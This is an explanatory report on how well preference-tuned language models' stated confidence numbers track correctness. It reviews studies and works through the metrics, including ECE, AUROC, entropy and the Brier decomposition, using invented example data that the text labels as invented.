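# Calibration and Spread of Stated Confidence in Preference-Tuned Language Models

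## What stated confidence is and how tuned models came to give it

A language model is a program that continues text. A user can ask it how likely its answer to a question is to be correct, and the number or phrase it writes in reply is its *stated confidence* (research papers mostly call this verbalised or verbal confidence). Most people who use a commercial chat model see only its text, so "85% sure" may be their only hint about which answers to check. Software built on such models can use the same figure to decide when to abstain or try again.

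For those purposes the number has to vary with the quality of the answer. In released chat models it varies little, since they tend to write 90, 95 or 100 whether the answer is right or wrong. A suspected cause is the way developers make these models, especially *preference tuning*, the stage in which a model learns from judgements about which response is better.

### From question to number

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and one token is added to the end of the text. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) includes a plain version of the request for stated confidence, which asks the model to answer a question and then give its confidence as an integer between 0 and 100, where 0 means no confidence and 100 means absolute certainty. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might write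 "Canberra" and then "95". It produces both the city and the number by continuing the text. No step looks up the probability the model assigned to "Canberra" and copies it into the reply. If the stated number tracks the chance that the answer is right, it does so because of training.

The stated confidence also depends on how tokens are picked. Suppose the model puts 40% on "95", 35% on "80" and the rest elsewhere. Always picking the most probable token, as Dai and Wang did, produces 95 every time and hides the fact that 80 was nearly as likely.

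The probabilities computed along the way supply a different measure, *token-probability confidence*. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's $T$ tokens gives the probability of writing exactly that answer:

$$P(\text{answer}) = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_T$$

Here $q_1$ is the probability of the first token given the question, $q_2$ that of the second given the question and the first token, and so on. Four tokens at 0.9 each multiply to 0.66, so long answers score low merely because they are long. An answer's probability is also split among its different wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided both problems by offering lettered options, so that one token represents the whole answer. For open questions, they showed the model an answer it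 had produced, asked whether the answer was true, and measured the probability of "True".

Agreement among repeated answers needs only text. The researcher asks the same question $M$ times and counts how often the answers $\hat{Y}_i$ match the answer under test, $\tilde{Y}$. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, write this as

$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{I}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}$$

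so seven Canberras in ten runs give 0.7. If the runs follow the model's own probabilities and the count treats paraphrases as equal, this share approaches the total probability of the answer in all its wordings as $M$ grows. Agreement is therefore a close relative of token-probability confidence. Stated confidence is not, and a model can write "95" after an answer that only four runs in ten would repeat.

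### Calibration, discrimination and spread

Take a model that writes 80% after every answer and gets 80 of 100 questions right. It is perfectly calibrated. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct at that confidence, or in symbols

$$\Pr(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

The usual summary of how far a model departs from this is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by the number of answers $n_b$ in it:

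$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b) \rvert$$

The model in the example fills one bin, with accuracy 0.80 and confidence 0.80, and its ECE is zero.

It is also useless for finding the 20 mistakes. *Discrimination* is how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. Its usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random incorrect one, with ties counted as half. Here every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing. The values also have no *spread*, which is how much of the scale they cover and how evenly.

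If the model instead writes 95% after each right answer and 65% after each wrong one, AUROC rises to 1, but ECE rises from zero to 0.17, mostly because the answers at 65% are never correct. Writing 99% and 98% instead would leave AUROC at 1 with hardly any spread. Each of the three properties can change without the others. Xiong and colleagues found a real case close to the first model. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 wrote 100% after every answer and was right 93.6% of the time. Its ECE was fairly low, at 0.064, but its stated confidence could not be used to separate right answers from wrong ones because it was the same for both.

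### The training stages

A *base model* has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. The standard method for turning one into an assistant comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which started from OpenAI's GPT-3. In the first step, *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), contractors wrote examples of good responses and the model trained on them by next-token prediction, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for some 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their preferences. Finally, the PPO algorithm adjusted the SFT model so that its responses received higher scores from the reward model. The last two steps are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newer method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), drops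 the reward model and trains directly on pairs of chosen and rejected responses.

SFT trains the model to write like the demonstrators, and preference tuning moves it towards what the judges liked. Neither step requires the model's confidence numbers to be well calibrated. Such numbers may be rare in both sets of data, in which case the way the model uses them comes from elsewhere or is a side effect of the training.

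Separating the effects of each training stage requires checkpoints from between the stages. Tülu 3, an open series built on Llama-3.1-8B, provides them, and *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) lists them in order: base, SFT, DPO, and a final model trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks of correctness. Comparing the base and SFT checkpoints isolates the effect of the demonstrations, while comparing SFT with DPO isolates that of preference tuning, though only as applied on top of that particular SFT. By far the most common test compares the base model with the released chat model, which measures the combined effect of all the stages. Another design trains two copies of one model on the same data by different methods. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) did this with Qwen3-4B and reported good calibration after SFT and worse calibration after DPO, although its starting model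 was already instruction-tuned.

Base models do not reliably give a number when asked for one, so researchers usually include worked examples in the prompt. A base model's stated confidence can therefore partly reflect the numbers in those examples. In early experiments with GPT-3, a fixed set of examples led the model to mimic the most recent one.

### How the numbers came into use

Those experiments come from *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, who knew of no earlier work that got a model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 10,000 addition and subtraction problems. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer and a confidence label equal to GPT-3's success rate on that type of problem. If GPT-3 got 19% of a type right, every example of that type had the label "19%".

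The skill only partly carried over to new problems. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below some number, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 16.4 percentage points, compared with 33.7 for token-probability confidence. On multiplication and division, stated confidence did worse, with a gap of 19.0 points compared with 9.4 for token-probability confidence. A constant guess did better than either, at 8.5.

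In the same experiments, the tuned model seemed to print a percentage only if that exact percentage had occurred in its training labels. When words replaced the numbers, arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than a scale running from "lowest" to "highest". In that set-up, a confidence label was just a token that training had tied to a level of success, and its ordinary meaning did not help.

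This SFT was aimed at calibration, whereas general-purpose tuning seemed to make calibration worse. Kadavath and colleagues had found that the token probabilities of large base models were well calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions, but those of RLHF models apparently were not. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the contrast famous with a pair of plots. On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, the probabilities that the pre-trained GPT-4 gave to options A to D closely matched how often those options were right. After post-training, the match was much worse. *DiCal* (2026) reports the same change for Llama-3.1-8B.

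The GPT-4 plots show token probabilities, not confidence the model was asked to state. They also compare only the pre-trained model with the final one, so they cannot show that preference tuning alone caused the loss of calibration. The loss may also be more superficial than it looks. Kadavath and colleagues corrected most of the miscalibration in their RLHF models with one temperature adjustment, a single constant that flattens all the probabilities without changing the order of the options within a question. Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration checks. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the public reports on nine recent models and found calibration results in none.

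*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the probabilities that tuned models state are better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to their answers. It used five tuned models, with 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (trivia) and SciQ (school science) and all 817 from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In one condition the model gave its best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0. In others it gave two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the team scored the most probable one. Several of the models did not expose the probabilities they assigned, so the team estimated them for all five by sampling ten answers per question and taking the most common answer, with its share of the ten as its probability. The table gives ECE (lower is better) for the sampled share, the stated number with one guess, and the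 stated number with four guesses, in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 / 0.054 | 0.256 / 0.234 / 0.065 | 0.451 / 0.389 / 0.203 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 / 0.041 | 0.219 / 0.201 / 0.056 | 0.445 / 0.350 / 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 / 0.075 | 0.216 / 0.265 / 0.151 | 0.432 / 0.440 / 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 / 0.048 | 0.409 / 0.345 / 0.274 |
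| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 / 0.069 | 0.266 / 0.196 / 0.105 | 0.405 / 0.386 / 0.231 |

Tian and colleagues concluded that stated confidence is typically better calibrated than sampled shares, often cutting ECE by half. That reduction depends heavily on asking the model for several guesses. With one guess, ChatGPT's ECE on SciQ fell by only about 9%, and both Claude models' stated confidence was worse calibrated than their sampled shares. When ChatGPT had to give a probability in a second turn, after answering, its ECE on SciQ was 0.340, well above the sampled figure. Better calibrated confidence also did not always rank answers better. For Llama-2 on TriviaQA, ECE halved, but a measure of how much accuracy improves when the least confident answers are discarded fell from 0.865 to 0.793. Part of that drop may come from less accurate answers, since the sampling method chose each answer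 by a vote among ten.

In this report's terms, the baseline is agreement among repeated answers, used as a substitute for token probability. With ten runs, it can only take values in steps of a tenth. Tian and colleagues did not measure a base model's stated confidence. They did compare Llama-2-70B before and after tuning, but only on its probabilities, which became worse calibrated. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a survey of the field by Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), credits the study with showing that stated numbers become better calibrated after RLHF. The study supports a narrower claim, that in models developers had already tuned, stated confidence was usually better calibrated than the baseline.

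Later results were less favorable to stated confidence. Ni et al. (2024), in *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, found the reverse ordering in every model they tried, with token-probability confidence tracking correctness better than stated confidence. Which signal tracks correctness better seems to depend on the models, the questions and how researchers extract each signal. Xiong and colleagues found that stated values were mostly between 80% and 100% and mostly multiples of five. This clustering at the top of the scale, called *saturation*, has persisted through several generations of models. In Dai and Wang's 2026 tests, three values made up between 78% and 92% of each model's responses.

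### One pattern, several possible causes

Suppose a tuned model has an estimate $e$ of its chance of being right and writes the number $c = f(e)$, where $f$, its *scale use*, maps estimates to numerals. This assumes that the model has such an estimate, for which Lin and colleagues found tentative support. A simple classifier could partly separate GPT-3's right answers from its wrong ones using the model's internal representation of the text. An observer sees only $c$. If $c$ is nearly always 90 or 95, tuning may have changed $e$, making the model's estimates high and close together. Or $e$ may still range from 0.4 to 0.99, while tuning has changed $f$ so that the model writes almost every estimate as 90 or 95.

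Tuning may have done neither. People round to fives and tens, and Ulmer and colleagues collect evidence that round numbers are also overrepresented in the text models learn from, with 100 especially common in newspaper articles and 50 in books and Reddit comments. A base model trained on such text could favour a few round numerals before anyone tunes it. Alternatively, pretraining might determine which numerals a model uses, and tuning might determine how often the high ones appear. A histogram of the tuned model's replies would then look the same as if tuning alone had determined both.

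## Describing how widely stated values are spread

Before asking what made a histogram narrow, one has to say how narrow it is. Researchers use several measures for this, and the measures can disagree. To compare them, suppose a model answers 100 different questions and states its confidence in each answer as a percentage:

| Stated confidence | 100 | 98 | 95 | 90 | 85 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
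| Number of answers | 20 | 3 | 38 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

### The measures

The model used nine of the 101 integers available. The most common value, 95, makes up 38% of its answers, and the three most common (95, 100 and 90) make up 78%. Multiples of five account for 97% of answers, compared with 21% if the model had used all 101 integers equally often. The *ceiling rate* is the share of answers at or above some high value, and it depends heavily on the cut-off. Here it is 81% for 90 and above, 61% for 95 and above, and 20% for 100 alone. The central 90% of answers, excluding the five lowest and the five highest, range from 80 to 100, which is a fifth of the scale.

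*Entropy* measures how evenly the answers are divided among the values. If $p_v$ is the share of answers with value $v$, then

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

The entropy $H$, measured in bits, is zero for a model that always writes the same number and 6.66 for one that uses all 101 integers equally often. The invented model scores 2.41. An effective number of values, $2^H$, is easier to picture. It is 5.3 here, which means the model's nine values have the same entropy as about 5.3 equally used values. Some researchers use natural logarithms, which give 1.67 for the same data, so an entropy can't be interpreted without its unit.

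The count of distinct values is the least stable of these measures, because rare values keep appearing as the sample grows. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, found this with language models that rated the quality of 15,406 responses from 0 to 100. When they kept only a third of the responses, the number of distinct ratings fell from 37 to about 28. They preferred the chance that two randomly drawn responses have the same rating, $\sum_v p_v^2$, which hardly changed. Its inverse is another effective number of values. For the invented answers, the chance of a tie is 24% and the effective number is 4.2, a little lower than the figure from entropy because it gives common values more weight. The models in that study used 33 to 37 distinct values, equivalent to only 7 to 12 equally used values, and placed 75% to nearly 100% of their ratings on multiples of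 five. They were rating quality, so clustering on round numbers is not limited to questions about confidence.

Shares, counts and entropies don't measure how far apart the stated values are. A model that divides its answers equally among 94, 95 and 96 has the same entropy as one that divides them equally among 10, 50 and 90. *On Verbalized Confidence Scores for LLMs* (Yang, Tsai and Yamada, 2024) therefore reports the variance of stated confidence alongside the number of distinct values. The standard deviation of the invented answers, which is the square root of their variance, is 8.2 percentage points. Variance doesn't show how many different values a model uses, and it can be large for a model that writes only 50 or 100, so a fair description needs at least one measure of each kind.

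### Across questions, across repeats and within one reply

The invented set has one reply per question, so its spread is spread across questions, which is the kind a user needs. Asking the same question many times gives another kind of spread, and a histogram that pools all the replies mixes the two:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{variance of the question averages} + \text{average variance within questions}$$

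If a model stated a confidence of either 70 or 100 at random, with equal probability on every question, its pooled histogram would be fairly wide. All of that width would come from the second term, and the stated values would carry no information about which questions were hard.

Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories*, measured how much ratings from Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied within each question. They showed each model its own reasoning and asked for a rating from 0 to 100, several times per question. The average standard deviation ranged from about 1 point for Gemini on MMLU-Pro, a broad test, to about 13 points for Claude on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. These figures may partly reflect differences in the reasoning being rated, because the team sampled several lines of reasoning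 for each question.

Holding the question, the reasoning and the answer fixed leaves only the model's probabilities for the next token. Sampling at temperature 1, which draws tokens with exactly those probabilities, would reproduce this distribution over many repeats. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, reduces it to a single number. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, recovered some of what gets lost. For a two-digit number they replaced each written digit with its average under the model's probabilities:

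$$\hat{c} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d \, P(\text{tens} = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d \, P(\text{units} = d)$$

Suppose a model writes 95, having assigned probabilities of 70% to 9 and 30% to 8 for the tens digit, and 80% to 5 and 20% to 0 for the units digit. Weighting each digit's value by its probability gives an adjusted confidence of 87 + 4 = 91. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which they are not, but the tens digit has much more effect on the result. On each of four classification datasets, Qwen3-32B wrote at most 12 distinct values, while the adjusted confidences took between 630 and 2,227.

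That jump is less impressive than it looks, because almost any quantity computed from probabilities will differ in some decimal place from one question to the next. It will have hundreds of distinct values even if they all lie close together. In the same experiments, AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670, so the next-token distribution contained only a little extra information about correctness.

Greedy decoding does not create the preference for round numbers either. Dai and Wang looked at the most probable tokens at the point where the model writes its confidence, and found 92% of the probability on multiples of five for LLaMA-4-Maverick and 94% for Qwen3-235B. When they sampled GPT-5.2 at temperature 1, multiples of five made up 88% of its replies, compared with 94% under greedy decoding. For Maverick, the share fell from 89% to 81%. Maverick's sampled share should be close to its 92% share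 of token probability, but it is 11 percentage points lower. Part of the gap may arise because Dai and Wang looked only at the top few tokens.

### Six models on the 0–100 scale

The same study has the most detailed public figures on the spread of stated confidence in recent large models. Dai and Wang gave six models 1,000 questions from MMLU, 1,319 from GSM8K and 817 from TruthfulQA, and took one greedy reply to each. The table shows their averages over the three datasets, plus a last column, not from the study, that gives the lowest entropy the shares in each row allow. A later section covers the results they got when they altered the scale.

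| Model | Commonest value | Top three | Distinct values | Multiples of five | Central 90%, share of scale | Entropy as printed (bits) | Lowest possible (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 85.3% | 21 | 94.2% | 12.4% | 1.42 | 1.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 92.1% | 17 | 96.5% | 6.9% | 0.95 | 1.37 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 78.2% | 28 | 88.7% | 10.5% | 1.88 | 1.99 |
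| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 81.5% | 24 | 90.1% | 9.2% | 1.71 | 1.93 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 88.6% | 19 | 92.1% | 9.1% | 1.12 | 1.71 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 90.3% | 15 | 95.3% | 7.8% | 1.01 | 1.62 |

Every model has a narrower spread than the invented one when measured by the central 90% of values, and all but Maverick are narrower or about as narrow when measured by the most common value. The most common value is 90 for both Llama models and 100 for Gemini and the smaller Qwen, so any single ceiling rate would treat them quite differently. For example, a cut-off at 95 would exclude the most common reply from both Llamas.

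The printed entropies cannot be right. Gemini's most common value accounts for 68.4% of its replies, and its three most common values account for 92.1%. Entropy is lowest when the replies are packed into as few values as possible, so the minimum occurs when the remaining 7.9% all fall on a fourth value. The third value must be at least as common as the fourth, so it also gets 7.9%, which leaves 15.8% for the second. The lowest possible entropy is therefore 1.37 bits, but the printed figure is 0.95. Averaging over datasets does not explain the difference, because the figures for MMLU alone have the same problem (0.98 printed, with a minimum of 1.43).

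A likely explanation is that the entropies were computed with natural logarithms but labelled as bits, since 1.37 bits is 0.95 in natural units. That would make the GPT, Gemini and Llama rows possible. The two Qwen rows would still be impossible, because their printed values of 1.12 and 1.01 are below their minimums of 1.19 and 1.12 in natural units.

Dai and Wang put GPT-5.2's accuracy on GSM8K at 78%, although GPT-4 had reached 93.6% in tests by Xiong and colleagues three years earlier. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, measured 94% for Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model. Something probably went wrong in Dai and Wang's prompting or marking, so the exact percentages in the table deserve less trust than the general pattern, which other teams have found independently. For example, on SST-2, a test of whether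 film reviews are positive or negative, Merdjanovska and colleagues got only eight distinct values from Qwen3-32B, and more than half of its replies were exactly 95.

The results by dataset suggest that the narrow spread does not simply reflect the models knowing most of the answers. If it did, each model's most common value should have had its largest share on MMLU, where the model was most accurate. In all six models, its share was smallest there. Gemini, for example, wrote 100 after 66% of its MMLU answers and 70% of its TruthfulQA answers, although its overall accuracy was 82% on MMLU and only 70% on TruthfulQA.

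### Saturation in small models

In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) tested preregistered predictions about saturation. The study covered seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters: two versions of Llama, two sizes of Qwen2.5, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and a Llama trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered 524 TriviaQA questions under greedy decoding. A minimal prompt told the model that it was answering trivia questions and should then state its confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100.

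Cacioli predicted that the average ceiling rate, the share of replies stating a confidence of 95 or above, would exceed 60%. It was 91.7%, and individual models ranged from 72.4% to 96.8%. Some replies contained no readable confidence, more often when the answer was right (18.8%) than when it was wrong (10.1%). A reanalysis that counted these replies as being at the ceiling raised the average only to 92.7%.

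The study also put each model through a *validity screen*, adapted from the checks that clinical personality questionnaires use to catch unusable response patterns. The screen calls any confidence of 50 or more "high" and sorts the answers into four groups:

| | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | $a$ | $b$ |
| Low confidence | $c$ | $d$ |

If the model used fewer than three distinct values, or more than 95% of its replies fall on one side of 50, the signal is invalid and the screen stops. If any of the four groups has fewer than five answers, the verdict is "insufficient". Otherwise the screen computes three quantities:

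$$L = \frac{b}{b+d}, \qquad F_p = \frac{c}{a+c}, \qquad RBS = F_p - (1 - L)$$

$L$ is the share of wrong answers given with high confidence, and $F_p$ is the share of right answers given with low confidence. $RBS$ is positive when low confidence is more common after right answers than after wrong ones. A signal is invalid if $L$ reaches 0.95, $F_p$ reaches 0.50 or $RBS$ exceeds 0.05, provided the statistical uncertainty is small enough. Borderline cases count as indeterminate.

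Cacioli predicted that at least four of the seven models would fail, and all seven did, each with more than 95% of its replies above 50. Two of them, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, never went below 50 in over 500 questions. Cacioli describes their confidence as a constant, but the data don't fully support this, because a model can stay above 50 and still vary. AUROC was between 0.527 and 0.683 across the seven models, so the few replies below the ceiling carried some information. Average confidence across the models was also lower on harder questions, with a rank correlation of 0.50 between confidence and question easiness.

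The cut-off at 50 makes the screen crude. The invented model at the start of this section would fail regardless of its accuracy, because all 100 of its values are at least 50. The earlier example model, which writes 95 after right answers and 65 after wrong ones, would also fail despite its AUROC of 1. A well-calibrated model would fail on an easy test because few of its answers deserved less than 50. "Invalid" is best read as "almost never states a confidence below 50%".

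However, easy questions do not explain how often Cacioli's models stated confidence of 95 or above. If a calibrated model gives a share $s$ of its answers such a rating (its ceiling rate), at least 95% of those answers must be right, so $s$ cannot exceed the model's accuracy divided by 0.95. Five of the seven models had accuracies between 59% and 76%, which would justify ceiling rates of at most 80%, but six of the seven had ceiling rates above 87%.

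A second prompt replaced the percentage with ten verbal classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Cacioli had expected this to rescue at least two of the failed models, but accuracy in five models fell to between 0.2% and 4.2%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed at 65%, but only 31% of its replies were readable, and the DeepSeek model did worse on both measures. The prompt's wording may have caused this. As printed, it asks the model to classify its confidence in "the answer above" without reasoning or explanation, but never tells it to answer the question. The result is therefore little evidence of whether words would produce more spread than numbers.

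Cacioli limits the main result to one bare prompt, greedy decoding, trivia questions and small, compressed models, and cites other work that found graded confidence in the larger Gemma 3 27B. The result also cannot show that tuning caused the saturation. The base version of Llama-3-8B gave no confidence numbers in early checks, so Cacioli dropped one hypothesis before registration.

### How much spread to expect

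A narrow distribution is only a fault if the chances of being right vary more than the stated numbers do. Let $Z$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, let $C$ be the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $a$ be the model's accuracy. The variance of $Z$ is $a(1-a)$. If the model is calibrated, a share $C$ of the answers at confidence $C$ is right, and the variance divides into two parts:

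$$a(1-a) = \text{Var}(C) + \mathbb{E}[C(1-C)]$$

The last term is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the stated confidence. It cannot be negative, so

$$\text{Var}(C) \le a(1-a)$$

The standard deviation of calibrated confidence can be as large as 50 percentage points at 50% accuracy, but no more than 22 points at 95% accuracy and 10 points at 99%. A model that becomes more accurate must use less of the scale to stay calibrated, which complicates comparing the spread of an older and a newer model on the same test.

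The bound is an upper limit, so a narrow spread cannot violate it. Only a model that writes 0 or 100 every time and is never mistaken reaches it. If the invented model were calibrated, its accuracy would equal its average confidence of 92%, and its standard deviation could be as high as 27 points. Its actual standard deviation of 8.2 points is compatible with calibration, and whether that is too small depends on the questions.

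A model can score 90% on two tests that call for different spreads of stated confidence. On the first, it has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, so it should state 90 every time, unless it can tell its good attempts at a question from its bad ones. On the second, it always gets the same 90% of questions right and the rest wrong, so it should ideally state 100 for those it gets right and 0 for those it gets wrong, which gives a standard deviation of 30 points. Judging the spread therefore requires the success rate on each question, not just overall accuracy.

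Researchers can estimate a model's success rate on each question by letting it try the question repeatedly. With $M$ tries at a question whose true success rate is $p$, chance adds $p(1-p)/M$ to the variance of the estimate, so ten tries make success rates look more varied than they are. Wang and colleagues used 50 tries per question on a large set of mathematics problems, and in 61% of cases the model solved the question every time or never. Real success rates can thus be heavily clustered too, so a model that knew its own abilities well would also state a few values most often, and zero would have to be one of them. In the same team's samples from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, however, fewer than 5% of replies stated a confidence below 50%.

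Comparing datasets can also test whether confidence changes with difficulty, without estimates for individual questions. Yang and colleagues compared the distribution of stated values on each dataset with the distribution over all datasets combined, reasoning that scores have little meaning if they look the same however hard the questions are. Comparing averages is even simpler, because a model that is calibrated on two tests must have an average confidence equal to its accuracy on each. Wang and colleagues did this with a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained with a reward for calibrated confidence. Its accuracy was 39.1 percentage points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

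## Scoring calibration when a few values dominate

Comparing average confidence with accuracy shows whether a model is overconfident overall, but not whether its individual numbers are any use. The standard scores go further, and clustering affects each of them differently. A small invented set of 100 answers is enough to show how:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
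| 95 | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| 90 | 30 | 29 | 97% |
| 70 | 10 | 4 | 40% |

The model is right 81 times, and its average confidence is 91%. It is overconfident at 95% and 70% and slightly underconfident at 90%. Its answers at 90% are right more often than those at 95%.

### Expected calibration error

ECE is the sum, over all bins, of the absolute difference between the number of right answers and the number implied by the stated confidence, divided by the total number of answers. A calibrated model would get 57 of the 60 answers at 95 right, and this model got 48, a shortfall of 9. The answers at 90 have a surplus of 2, and those at 70 have a shortfall of 3. If each value has its own bin, ECE is (9 + 2 + 3)/100 = 0.14. Merging bins can lower ECE but never raise it. If 90 and 95 share a bin, the surplus cancels part of the shortfall and ECE is (7 + 3)/100 = 0.10.

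The usual method, set out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), uses bins of equal width. With ten bins, the result here depends on which bin gets the answers on the boundary. If bins include their lower edge, 90 and 95 share the top bin and ECE is 0.10. If they include their upper edge, 90 falls into the bin below and ECE is 0.14. This hardly matters for a continuous measure, which rarely lands exactly on an edge, but stated confidence often does because both it and bin edges tend to be round numbers.

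ECE also depends on the number of bins. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, Dai and Wang got an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins, 0.095 with fifteen and 0.102 with twenty. For LLaMA-4-Maverick, it rose from 0.115 to 0.145. With equal numbers of answers in each bin, they got 0.051 for GPT-5.2 and 0.078 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. Splitting a crowded bin cannot lower ECE, so if these figures are right, the drop must come from merging the rarer values.

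When data are clustered, equal-sized bins also have to split tied answers arbitrarily. In the invented set, ten bins of ten answers would split the 95s into six groups, and ECE would be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.18, depending on the order in which the tied answers were stored.

Giving each common value its own bin avoids these choices. Rare values still need grouping, because the accuracy of one or two answers is mostly chance. For example, ten perfectly calibrated answers at ten different values around 70, each in its own bin, would add about 0.04 to the ECE of a 100-answer set, since each bin would be off by roughly 0.3 if the answer was right or 0.7 if it was wrong.

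### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (c_i - z_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $z_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and the calculation needs no bins. The score is strictly proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. The invented model scores 0.1535. A model with the same answers that wrote 81 every time would score 0.1539, so the three values are barely more useful than a well-chosen constant.

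Murphy's decomposition from 1973 shows why. Let $n_v$ be the number of answers at value $v$, $a_v$ their accuracy and $a$ the overall accuracy. Then

$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_v \frac{n_v}{N}(v - a_v)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_v \frac{n_v}{N}(a_v - a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{a(1-a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The derivation in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) has two steps. First, among answers with stated confidence $v$ and accuracy $a_v$, the average squared error is $(v-a_v)^2$ plus the variance of the outcomes, $a_v(1-a_v)$. Second, by the law of total variance, the average of $a_v(1-a_v)$ over all answers is the total variance of the outcomes minus the variance of the accuracies.

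Reliability is a penalty for miscalibration, despite its name, and resolution measures how much accuracy differs from one stated value to another. For a calibrated model, reliability is zero and resolution equals the variance of the stated confidence. The invented set gives:

| | At 95 | At 90 | At 70 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0.0135 | 0.0013 | 0.0090 | 0.0238 |
| Resolution | 0.0001 | 0.0074 | 0.0168 | 0.0242 |

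The uncertainty term of the Brier score is 0.1539. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution exceeds its reliability. This model's forecasts meet that criterion, with resolution 0.0004 higher than reliability.

The 60 answers at 95 contribute almost nothing to resolution. When most answers share one confidence value, their accuracy largely determines the overall accuracy, so the two cannot differ much. The resolution of a saturated model therefore depends on the few answers at other values. Here, more than two thirds of it comes from the ten answers at 70. If six of those had been right instead of four, total resolution would have fallen by more than half.

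The three terms add up exactly only if each distinct stated value is its own group, as *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* (2023) describes. If 90 and 95 were in one group, the terms would add up to 0.1497 instead of 0.1535.

Resolution also ignores whether accuracy rises or falls with confidence. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that a forecaster who gives 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't has the highest possible resolution. Likewise, the invented model's answers at 90 raise its resolution because they are unusually accurate, even though it gave them less confidence than its answers at 95.

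### AUROC and tied pairs

AUROC does take direction into account. If $c^+$ is the confidence of a random right answer and $c^-$ that of a random wrong one,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c^+ > c^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c^+ = c^-)$$

Pairing each of the 81 right answers with each of the 19 wrong ones gives 1,539 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 510 of them and the lower in 400. The other 629, or 41%, are ties. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (510 + 314.5)/1,539, or about 0.54. Its standard error is about 0.08 because there are so few wrong answers.

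AUROC would be 0.74 if the model had a finer signal that ordered every tied pair correctly, and 0.33 if that signal ordered them all wrongly. An AUROC near 0.5 can therefore mean that the model has no signal that separates its right answers from its wrong ones, or that it has one but writes the same number for both.

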